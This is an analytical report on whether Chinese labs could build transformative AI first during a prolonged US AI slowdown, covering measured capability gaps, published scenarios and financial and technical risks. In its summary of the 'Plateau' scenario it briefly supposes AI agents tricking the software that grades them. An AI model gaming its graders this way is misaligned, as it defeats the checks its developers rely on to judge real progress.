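# Could China reach transformative AI first after a United States AI winter?

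## What the scenario says and what it requires

A few companies in the United States make the world's most capable AI models, and Chinese companies have trailed them by some months. In this scenario, AI development in the United States slows for years because investors pull out, the methods stop producing gains, or the companies or the government choose to go slower. Chinese labs carry on with revenue from their home market, state money and methods that need fewer advanced chips. One of them builds transformative AI before the United States recovers.

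This forecast already influences American policy. Dario Amodei, who heads the US lab Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's, because slowing further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

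### Terms

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky defined the term this way in a 2016 blog post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The definition is based on AI's effects, so a system could count as TAI while lacking many human abilities.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks. A system that automated most of chemistry and engineering but did badly at everything else might be transformative AI (TAI) without being AGI, and an AGI too expensive for wide use would not yet be TAI. Many forecasts are about AGI, so their dates may not hold for TAI.

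An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI and confidence in it collapse and progress slows, as happened in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. It is one kind of US slowdown, which here means any long fall in the pace of US frontier development. Other kinds include a technical plateau in a still well-funded industry and a deliberate decision to go slower, usually for safety, which people in the field call pacing.

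The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. It comes mainly from advanced chips, which US export controls keep largely out of China's reach. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can run or modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and sells access to the model.

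### Four conditions

The scenario comes true only if all of the following hold:

1. US frontier development slows for a long time before anyone there reaches TAI.
2. Chinese labs stay funded and keep aiming at TAI.
3. With the chips and methods they have, Chinese labs keep up a high enough pace without a US leader to follow.
4. The slowdown lasts long enough for them to arrive first.

The scenario requires all four conditions to hold. If each had an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the scenario's probability would be about 6%. The conditions also depend on one another, because the cause of the slowdown affects the second and third as well as the first. A technical plateau would probably stop Chinese labs at the same point as American ones, and a financial bust might frighten Chinese investors too, but a US government decision to slow down would leave Chinese labs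 free to continue.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. An essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues against the common intuition that China would keep advancing at about its present rate and eventually take the lead if the United States slowed. Chinese labs now gain a good deal from copying the leader and using techniques that others have already proven, and they have roughly a sixteenth of the compute of the top US labs. Their present speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast they would advance without a leader to follow.

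A simple calculation shows how much the fourth condition depends on the third. Suppose that TAI lies five years of normal US progress beyond today's US frontier (an illustrative figure), that the US slowdown starts now, and that Chinese labs are seven months behind, so they have 67 months of normal US progress to make. At the normal US pace, this would take them 67 months, and they would arrive first if the slowdown delayed the United States by eight months in total. At half that pace, it would take them 134 months, a little over eleven years, and the slowdown would have to delay the United States by more than six years.

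Overtaking the United States would not guarantee that China reached TAI first. By the same calculations, Chinese labs could pass stalled US labs within a year or two and still be far from TAI when US development resumed, with whatever compute advantage the United States had kept.

### Claims that are easy to confuse with the scenario

A country can use AI more widely than any other while relying on models that somebody else surpassed months before, so the lead in using AI that people often attribute to China does not show who will build TAI first, even if that lead is real. Wide use does matter for the second condition, because customers bring in money. Qian argues that many accounts of a Chinese advantage mistake ambitions for achievements. In consumer chatbots, at least, the United States appears to lead: according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI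 risk, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance has about 380 million users a month, and OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

China does lead in open-weight models, which anyone may download. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing lab Moonshot, was the strongest of them. But the strongest US models are closed, and several American companies are ahead of China overall. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

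The scenario requires Chinese labs only to keep advancing while American labs slow down. A much bolder claim is that China will overtake a United States still running at full speed, which would require Chinese labs to advance faster than American ones for long enough to close the whole lead. A reader can reject the bolder claim and still find the scenario plausible. The bolder claim gained attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Nearly two years later, 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models are about level with American models from six and a half months earlier.

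### The US lead in late 2026

The lead is how many months earlier US models reached the capability that the best Chinese models have now. ChinaTalk's essay credits the research organisation Epoch AI with the most thorough work on it. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that between 2023 and December 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

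For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day when the best US score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap comes from the start of the series. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

In a more recent case, from Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The best US score had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By Epoch's rule, the US lead on 20 April was therefore five months. The lead then grew by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, which is one reason two accurate measurements taken a few months apart can differ so much.

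The May 2026 table goes with Epoch's other well-known figure, an average gap of four months between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones from January to May 2026. The open-weight models at the top of the table are Chinese, so open-weight models cannot be closer to the frontier than Chinese models in general. The four-month figure is lower than the seven-month average for Chinese models because the two averages cover different periods and Epoch applied a more lenient test to the open-weight models. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results to see how far the scores might vary by chance, and it counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the gap rose from four months to six, which removes most of the difference between the two averages.

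Epoch gives a reason to think that even six months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own test suite and put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

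In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and in simulated corporate networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In the networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so the lead had shrunk on these tasks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The narrowing may not have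 lasted. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, places the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

All of these numbers give the age of the US models that Chinese labs have now matched, which may be quite different from the time those labs will need to match today's best. The difference shows after a jump at the frontier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its result for GLM-5.2 does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Broader tests show the same pattern. *How far behind is open-source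 AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated from the Artificial Analysis index that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 in June, matched a US model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already stood at 60.

The late November 2026 reports of a gap of up to nine months are projections. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and argues, without giving a calculation, that new obstacles could stretch this to nine. It also cites Epoch for a general gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but this appears to be Epoch's figure for cyber only.

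The obstacles are real. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. One of the report's unnamed sources partly blamed the delay on US labs' growing success in blocking distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations said that the usual six months between its major releases could become twelve or more if it lost overseas compute entirely, and that Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027.

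Delays like these increase the measured lead, which grows until a better Chinese model appears. It is still unclear how much they will add. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data-centre operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and that US officials will decide case by case.

Nearly every figure above has another source of error because the measurements date models by public release. Suppose a US lab finishes a model in January, tests it and uses it internally, and releases it in May. A Chinese lab finishes an equal model in October and releases it in November. The release dates are six months apart, but the US lab had the capability nine months earlier. The ChinaTalk essay argues that this is roughly what happens, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models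 in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, and it adds two months to the US lead to account for the difference. Epoch acknowledges that closed labs do not always release their most capable models and that it can score only models with enough public results.

Adding two months to the seven again gives nine, this time for reasons unrelated to chip rules or distillation. The two months are one writer's estimate, which nobody outside the labs can check. Still, the date a lab has a model matters more for who reaches TAI first than the date customers get it, because the lab can use an unreleased model for its own research. Seven months is the better-measured figure for the US lead in late 2026, but the true lead is more likely to be longer than shorter.

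## Published versions of the scenario

Several published scenarios describe China gaining on the United States in AI. In some of them, American companies never slow down, and China catches up or overtakes them anyway. In others, the American AI industry slumps and China wins customers, but nobody builds TAI. No known published scenario describes a US slowdown that lets a Chinese lab build TAI first.

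### China overtakes a booming United States

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), a forecast on the web forum LessWrong, gives the fullest account of a Chinese win. Its author had worked on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. The story follows one timeline until January 2033, when AI takes over all the coding at AI companies. It then branches according to the length of "takeoff", the period from that point to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at most important cognitive tasks). A US company wins if takeoff lasts months, because American companies enter it with more compute, but China has time to catch up if it lasts years.

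China starts preparing in late 2026, when Beijing sees American AI companies using their revenue to build better models, which then bring in more revenue, and realises how far its own chips lag. It triples state spending on the chip supply chain to about $120 billion a year. The hardest part is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon, in which the Dutch company ASML leads. By taking apart ASML's older machines, hiring its former staff and hacking its computers, China repeats ASML's technical progress in half the time. It mass-produces chips of roughly 2020 quality on its own machines by late 2027 and much finer ones by early 2031. By then, China makes half as much AI computing power a year as the Western supply chain, up from a tenth six years earlier.

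Robots help close the rest of the gap. In 2032, China has 200 million robots building and working in chip factories, five times as many as the United States. From 2031, Chinese output of AI chips doubles every year while Western output grows 1.6-fold. Over three years, that multiplies Chinese output by eight and Western output by four, just enough to make up a twofold gap. Chinese chips are also cheaper, because Chinese suppliers take almost no profit and their factories cost less to run. Computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, costs a US company $2,500 and a Chinese one $500.

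In early 2033, the leading US company finds a way for AI systems to learn on the job and pool what their separate copies have learned. Chinese spies report it, and within months several other companies in both countries have invented it too. Progress now depends on how many systems a country has gathering experience at work and on its researchers' judgement about which ideas to try. China has more robots gathering experience and five times as many researchers, who together are worth about twice America's after adjusting for quality. China takes the lead in early 2034.

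Later that year, the United States steps up its sabotage of Chinese AI companies. China strikes back and blockades Taiwan, which cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by 40%. By the end of 2034, China has fully automated AI research, and by June 2035 it has a cheap superintelligence, with the United States about four months behind.

This story has no American AI winter. The top four US AI companies take in more than $1 trillion a year by late 2028, and in 2031 investors value the four biggest winners at over $60 trillion. The story is therefore a version of the bolder claim that China can overtake the United States even without a US slowdown. The United States may even reach TAI first. At the end of 2032, American companies are still ahead, and AI does about half of the tasks that made up the 2024 economy, which could already count as TAI. In that case, China would be first only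 to superintelligence.

The 2034 crossover is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. If Chinese output had grown 1.8-fold a year instead of doubling, China would have needed about six years to close the gap instead of three, and the story's race would have ended before then. The lithography dates matter for the same reason, and romeo has lost some confidence in them. He wrote the story over three Sundays and does not claim to have researched it well. After talking to experts, he lowered his probability that China reaches the lithography milestones by those dates from 50% to about 30%.

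Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has no US slowdown either. It describes two futures for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects TAI to have arrived. In the better one, the United States tightens its export controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the worse one, it leaves loopholes in those controls open. Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese firms could then overtake America, but in the scenario itself Americans still develop the technology first, and Chinese models stay a few months behind and slightly less capable. China gains mainly by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap systems abroad.

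In Anthropic's account, Chinese labs stay close to American ones largely by using American technology. They distil American models, use those models in their own research, and train on American chips that they smuggle in, buy under licence or rent overseas. A US slowdown would leave them fewer new models to learn from, so the scenario is not evidence that they could keep up their pace alone. Anthropic competes with these labs and wrote the paper to argue for tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress how much they rely on American companies.

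### The United States slumps and nobody builds TAI

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the kind of slump that is missing from both of those stories. It starts from the premise that language models seem to improve less for each extra dollar spent and that their makers have no clear route to profit. If investors lose faith, US companies lay off skilled staff, raise their prices and turn to military contracts. Their products may then cost too much for wide use.

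China suffers less because its money comes from state investment, subsidies and private capital, and because universities, small firms and hedge funds do some of the AI development. Its developers favour small, cheap, open models, which they sell to developing countries that Western companies have neglected. Chinese systems become the standard across much of the world, and each layer a country adopts makes it harder to switch away.

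Chatham House offers this as "only one hypothetical future". The scenario bears on whether Chinese companies would stay funded, although the institute gives no figures for how well protected they are. It does not discuss TAI or where China would get the chips to build it. It sees Chinese companies as strong at steadily improving practical products, which they could keep doing without ever aiming at TAI. The claim about slowing progress has also held up poorly, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large gains in cyber capability within four months.

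Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley’s AI investment bubble bursts?* suggests that authoritarian governments could keep pursuing transformative AI after the American bubble has burst, an ambition that Chatham House leaves out.

*Advanced AI* (2025), a study by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios. In one of them, "Plateau", AI progress hits a technical ceiling. Labs run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. A trade war and the threat of recession scare off investors. In 2027, the leading company bets on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the bet fails, AI shares crash and an AI winter begins. In the other, it succeeds and interest revives, but criminals get hold of powerful open-weight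 agents and cause havoc online.

China does not take the lead in either ending. Before the bet, officials and defence analysts have already stopped believing that AI will give anyone a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race has faded. China keeps investing in AI for cyber operations, but only as one priority among many. The winter is also short. Investors start to return during 2028, while Chinese labs advancing at half the normal US pace could need a US delay of more than six years to take the lead.

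### The two closest matches

*AI Global Scenario-Planning* (2025), an issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter *The Prompt* by Sam Brannen, describes a scenario with most of the elements of this one. Brannen's team at OpenAI, Intelligence & Investigations, sketched four futures for the following two years by varying compute and AI adoption. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", looser export controls, Chinese technical breakthroughs and a US economic slowdown together make China the world leader in models, chips and adoption.

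The sketch is one sentence long, so it does not explain how a weaker American economy would slow American labs, and it does not mention TAI. Its two-year span also demands a lot of Chinese labs. If they started seven months behind and US development stopped completely, they could catch up within two years at less than a third of the normal US pace. If the recession only halved the US pace, closing the same gap would require about 80% of the normal US pace, even as the US labs they learn from slowed down.

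A blogger who republished Brannen's text with a commentary from a Chinese viewpoint gave this future a 20% chance. The blogger thought it would require either a collapse of export controls or a major American economic crisis. OpenAI's version combines looser controls, an economic slowdown and Chinese breakthroughs, so the blogger's estimate is for a scenario that requires fewer things to happen.

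The other close match, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), is a piece of fiction from April 2025 that borrows most of its technical assumptions from *AI 2027*. In the story, a trade war grows into a depression, and most American AI companies close or nearly close. In late 2026, China invades Taiwan, where engineers at the chipmaker TSMC destroy their own factory to keep China from taking it. A replacement would take more than four years to build. The US president then limits the share of chips that the leading American lab may use for itself, while China pools its chips in an all-out push for AGI.

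By early 2027, a fictional Chinese lab has a model called A1 that does AI research slightly better than the lab's best human. China has also been stealing most of the important American breakthroughs, and with A1 it finally has an edge. But A1 makes research only about three times faster, because its many copies think too much alike to work as separate researchers. Progress slows everywhere because no new chips are available, and by the end of the year the world is heading for an AI winter. In this timeline, nobody builds superhuman AI before 2030.

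This story has the US slump, the determined Chinese effort and a brief Chinese lead, but it ends before anyone could turn that lead into TAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained in the comments that it ends too soon and asked what happens in 2028 and 2029. Another commenter strongly doubted that it would be so hard to make copies of one model think differently. If that objection is right, A1 would speed up Chinese research much more, and the story might end with a Chinese lab far ahead, though still short of chips. Yitz does not consider the timeline the most likely path and wrote it to show that superhuman AI this decade is not inevitable.

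### The case for an American win

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had China trailing the United States by three to six months through 2028. Many readers thought this underrated China. The group replied with *Why America Wins*, which argues mainly from compute. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expects little change through 2027.

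A fivefold advantage in compute can produce a lag of only a few months because many companies share each country's compute. Google, which probably has the most, has about 15% of the world total, OpenAI has 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek has barely 1%. The group assumes that from 2026 China gathers 10% of world compute in a single national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. The largest American project then has only one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese one. Ideas also leak between labs through publications, job moves and spying, which keeps any one lab from getting far ahead.

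The group argues that researchers need compute to test their ideas, in response to readers who had said that China's many researchers could make up for its shortage of chips. In the group's model, AI that enlarged the research workforce a thousandfold, with every new worker as good as the best human, would make progress only 25 times faster. Having two to four times as many researchers as the United States would therefore help China very little.

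The group intended its assumption about pooling to be generous to China, and it was. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs have about a sixteenth of the compute of the top American labs, whereas China's national project was forecast to have at least half as much as its American rival. The measured US lead is about seven months, slightly more than forecast, and the actual lead is probably longer.

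The argument depends on timing. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive acceleration in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmakers will still be far behind, and it agrees that China "will be in a strong position" if the acceleration comes only in the 2030s. By then, China's plentiful energy would matter more, and China might be making large numbers of its own chips unless the United States enforces its controls much more strictly. This is roughly the situation in romeo's slow branch, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. A long US slowdown could push the acceleration into the 2030s, so the case for an American win is much weaker after an AI winter.

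### Assembling the scenario from parts

A reader could build the full scenario by combining the American bust from Chatham House, the continued ambition from Computer Weekly, and the Chinese chips and Chinese superintelligence from romeo. Each element may be plausible in its own story, but some of them are incompatible.

In romeo's story, Beijing triples its spending on chips because American AI companies are booming and it fears it will never catch up. A bust would remove that reason. In "Plateau", where the technology disappoints, the sense of a race fades in both countries. The pieces also differ on export controls. OpenAI's scenario of a Chinese win combines an American slowdown with looser controls, while Chatham House thinks a bust might lead Washington to impose new ones.

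Whether China would aim at TAI at all is also uncertain. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, treats this as an open question. The possibilities range from Beijing racing for the frontier to Beijing concentrating on spreading AI through the economy and occasionally building a large model, partly to keep the United States focused on the frontier. Romeo, Yitz and the AI Futures Project all write about a China that races.

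The biggest gap is that none of these stories shows a Chinese lab working towards TAI for years while American labs stand still, leaving it nobody to follow. Romeo's China learns of the crucial method from spies in American companies, Yitz's China steals American breakthroughs, and Anthropic's China distils American models. Estimating the probability of the full scenario therefore requires separate evidence about that period.

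The lack of a complete published version is only weak evidence against the scenario. These authors had other purposes, and a story with a long American AI winter, a long period of Chinese progress and a late arrival of transformative AI is harder to write than one that ends in 2027 or 2028. But without a complete version, nobody has yet checked in public whether the conditions can all be true together.

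### Why a detailed story is not evidence of likelihood

Every event added to a scenario is one more thing that has to happen for the scenario to come true. The added detail can still make it feel more convincing, because each event seems to lead naturally to the next. There are many possible futures in which China builds TAI first, but far fewer in which it does so in 2035 with domestic lithography, 200 million robots and a blockade of Taiwan.

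Scenario writers know that even the most plausible detailed story can still be very unlikely. romeo reproduces the instructions from a workshop where he practised writing scenarios. Participants were to keep going until an imaginary critic could think of no change that would make the story more plausible, "besides just removing content". Removing content never makes a story less likely, since every future that fits the longer version also fits the shorter one. The exercise therefore produces the most likely story among equally detailed ones.

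The whole scenario can be unlikely even if most of its steps are likely. The lithography dates have a 30% chance by romeo's estimate. The scenario also depends on five other steps: a slow takeoff, a learning method that rewards wide use, the robots, the faster growth in chip output, and a Chinese lead that survives American sabotage. For illustration, if each of these has an assumed 70% chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about a 5% chance.

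The dates in such stories are easy to misread too. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI when the scenario came out, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. The median is the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It can fall well after the most likely single year because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

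Readers also can't learn much from how often China wins in published scenarios. *The future of AI*, the web edition of the Centre for Future Generations study that contains "Plateau", describes its five futures as chosen partly to provoke thought and to let officials test policies against very different conditions. Other scenarios were chosen to support an argument.

A Chinese win is more likely than any single story of how it happens, because its probability is the total over all possible routes. Chinese labs might get enough compute without romeo's robots, for example, or reach TAI by a method that nobody has described. The stories are still useful because they give dates and quantities that other people can check. Writing one also led romeo to research Chinese lithography, which changed his view of it.

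The table compares the seven scenarios with the four conditions.

| Scenario | US frontier development slows before TAI | Chinese labs stay funded and aim at TAI | Chinese labs keep up the pace without a US leader | The slowdown lasts long enough for China to arrive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| romeo, slow takeoff | No, US companies boom | Yes, with heavy state spending | Partly: China makes its own chips but takes ideas from US labs until 2034 | No slowdown; China reaches superintelligence first anyway |
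| Chatham House | Yes, after a financial bust | Funding holds up; no mention of TAI | No mention | No mention |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Plateau" with a winter | Yes, from a technical ceiling and a lack of funding | Some investment continues; no push for TAI | No mention | No, investors start to return in 2028 |
| Anthropic, worse scenario | No | Yes | No, the labs rely on US models and chips | No slowdown; the US develops TAI first |
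| OpenAI, "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics" | The economy slows; no detail on US labs | State spending on AI; no mention of TAI | Assumes so, with looser controls and Chinese breakthroughs | China leads within two years; no mention of TAI |
| Yitz | Yes, from a depression, a chip shortage and limits on chip use | Yes, China pools its chips | Briefly ahead with the help of stolen US work, then stalls | Unknown; the story ends in 2027 without TAI |
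| AI Futures Project | No | Yes, through one national project | No, China follows a few months behind | No slowdown; the US wins |

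## How likely a long US slowdown is

### A test for a slowdown

Some published scenarios include a US slump, but none quantifies how much progress US labs lose. A forecast needs such a measure so that people can agree afterwards whether the slowdown happened. One workable definition of a slowdown is a two-year period in which the best US models improve, on average, no more than half as fast as in 2024 to 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index could be used to measure this.

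With two years at half speed, the United States would lose a year of normal progress. It would lose the same amount if progress stopped for one year and was normal the next, which would also pass the test. If TAI is five years of normal US progress away and the United States loses one year, a Chinese lab seven months behind would arrive first only if it kept up nearly the normal US pace. At half that pace, the lab would arrive first only if the United States lost more than six years on the way to TAI. A slowdown that only just passes the test therefore meets the scenario's first condition but may fail the fourth, that it lasts long enough.

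Capability scores are a late sign of a slowdown, because labs keep some finished models private for months. Training compute and investment give earlier warning. If the largest US training runs used no more compute than those of two years before, a slowdown would probably be under way. Investment would have to fall a long way to be a strong sign. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending (money for lasting assets such as data centres and chips) of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and its figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024. If the four halved their spending, they would still spend nearly 50% more than in 2024 and add chips quickly. A fall of two-thirds that lasted two years would be a much stronger sign.

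A fall in share prices alone does not count as a long slowdown. By late November 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies had fallen 11.6% from its October high and Nvidia 48% from its peak for the year, according to Fakti.bg's *Wall Street Journal*, a summary of that newspaper's analysis. AFP calculated in Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing': Is AI euphoria ceasing on Wall Street?* that seven big technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in market value in six weeks. Yet in early December, L.A. Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) reported that the companies were continuing with their plans. The only cut in Fitzgerald's October figures was $5 billion at Microsoft, which blamed suppliers for delivering computing capacity late.

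### A financial bust

Technology companies are building data centres years before they know how much customers will pay to use them. If investors lose patience, raising money gets harder and companies postpone construction. Chipmakers and builders then lose orders, which frightens investors further. This would hurt AI labs, which need investors' money to cover their losses and new data centres to train bigger models.

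Adding SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, brings planned spending for 2026 to as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, one of the biggest buyers of computing capacity, ended November with annualised revenue (its current rate multiplied up to a full year) of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target. As a result, shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell about 8% on the morning of 4 December, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. Fakti.bg, citing Axios, gives forecasts of up to $7 trillion in investment by 2030 and at most $3.6 trillion in revenue from it.

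Comparing $828 billion with $50 billion exaggerates the problem, because data centres last for years and OpenAI is only one customer. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in the year to the third quarter and Microsoft's grew 48%. Nicholas Mersch, a fund analyst quoted in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), argued in March that this boom differs from the dot-com years because customers are using the new capacity. But some of those customers are AI labs that pay with money from investors, including Amazon and Microsoft, so part of the cloud growth would disappear if the labs ran short of funds.

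The big technology companies first paid for their data centres in cash, but in 2026 they turned increasingly to investors. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and in June Google's parent, Alphabet, announced plans to raise $80 billion by selling shares (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*). In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36 billion left over after capital spending. A year later they were $45 billion short, according to Financial Times figures (Finance.ua, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*). Goldman Sachs expects the big technology companies' debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*).

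Smaller companies that rent out AI chips are in a weaker position. In late November, investors demanded a yield of almost 18% to hold bonds of CoreWeave, the best known of them, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. CoreWeave has said it will not sell ordinary bonds at such yields and will borrow against its customers' contracts instead. Nvidia, its chip supplier, has promised to buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell, so Nvidia now carries some of CoreWeave's risk. The European Central Bank has warned that commitments like this make it harder to see who would bear the losses on AI debt.

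Ratings agencies take the danger seriously. In November 2026, S&P Global Ratings named an "AI bubble burst" and mass layoffs as the most likely risks in the AI race over the next three years, according to the Indian news agency ANI. This only ranks the risks against one another, and ANI's account gives no probability for any of them. S&P said that markets fund most US investment in AI, so losses could spread to banks and investors around the world. The Standard's *Fitch warns AI market correction emerging as major global credit risk* reports that Fitch had already called an AI correction a major threat to credit in July. In Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*, Fitch projects that a 35% fall in US share prices over six months would cause a US recession.

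These warnings are about lenders, shareholders and the wider economy, all of which could suffer badly while AI development carried on. The third-quarter figures allow a rough estimate of how much investment would fall without outside money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion, and the first three together spent $45 billion more than they brought in. Without loans, new share sales or savings, the four could still have spent about $162 billion, a cut of 22%. Over a year, that would be about $650 billion, more than two and a half times what they spent in 2024.

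A recession would also reduce the cash the companies earn from advertising, shopping and software, and shareholders might demand more of what remained. But that cash would have to fall by more than half to force spending back to the 2024 level. They could choose to cut that deeply if they stopped believing in AI. About three-quarters of Microsoft's spending now goes on chips and other short-lived equipment, which is easier to cut quickly than half-finished buildings. So far the companies have preferred to save on staff. Amazon has eliminated about 17,000 corporate jobs in 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon Shares Dip Nearly 2% as AI Sell-Off Spreads to Big Tech*, and Microsoft has offered voluntary departures to about 60,000 employees. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion in 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手*.

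OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed because they have no older business to fund them. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, which should protect it for some time, while OpenAI has ruled out a listing in 2026. But the frontier depends on whichever lab has the best model, so a bust would not pass the test if only one lab failed. Google would have to slow down as well, and it can pay for its own models. A bust would also leave the existing chips in place, and the surviving labs could rent them cheaply.

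However, some of the cash-rich companies may not want to spend their money at the frontier. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are content for others to lead there. If money became tight, their companies might stop training expensive models and concentrate on renting out chips. Fewer American companies would then be working at the frontier, so US progress could stall more easily.

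### A technical plateau

Chatham House wrote in December 2025 that language models were hitting a plateau, but it conflated a plateau with diminishing returns. Under diminishing returns alone, each gain costs more than the last, but progress can stay fast for years if spending grows fast enough. On a plateau, the gains nearly stop however much a lab spends.

Suppose capability rises one step each time training compute doubles. A lab that quadruples its compute every year gains two steps a year. If it can only double its compute each year, it gains one. Two years of this halved progress would pass the test, even though the method works as well as before.

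Evidence from 2026 so far suggests that AI progress has not plateaued. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI helping to build AI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had said the same about the whole industry in September, dating the change to roughly that summer. The jump in hacking skills that AISI measured in April is also consistent with continued progress.

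METR's finding covers one company and tasks with clear instructions, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. There is also some evidence of a slowdown. The Wall Street Journal blamed much of OpenAI's stalled revenue on the disappointing debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. But Google stumbled earlier in the year while the frontier kept advancing, so a single weak release is only weak evidence of a wider slowdown. Several in a row from different labs would be stronger evidence.

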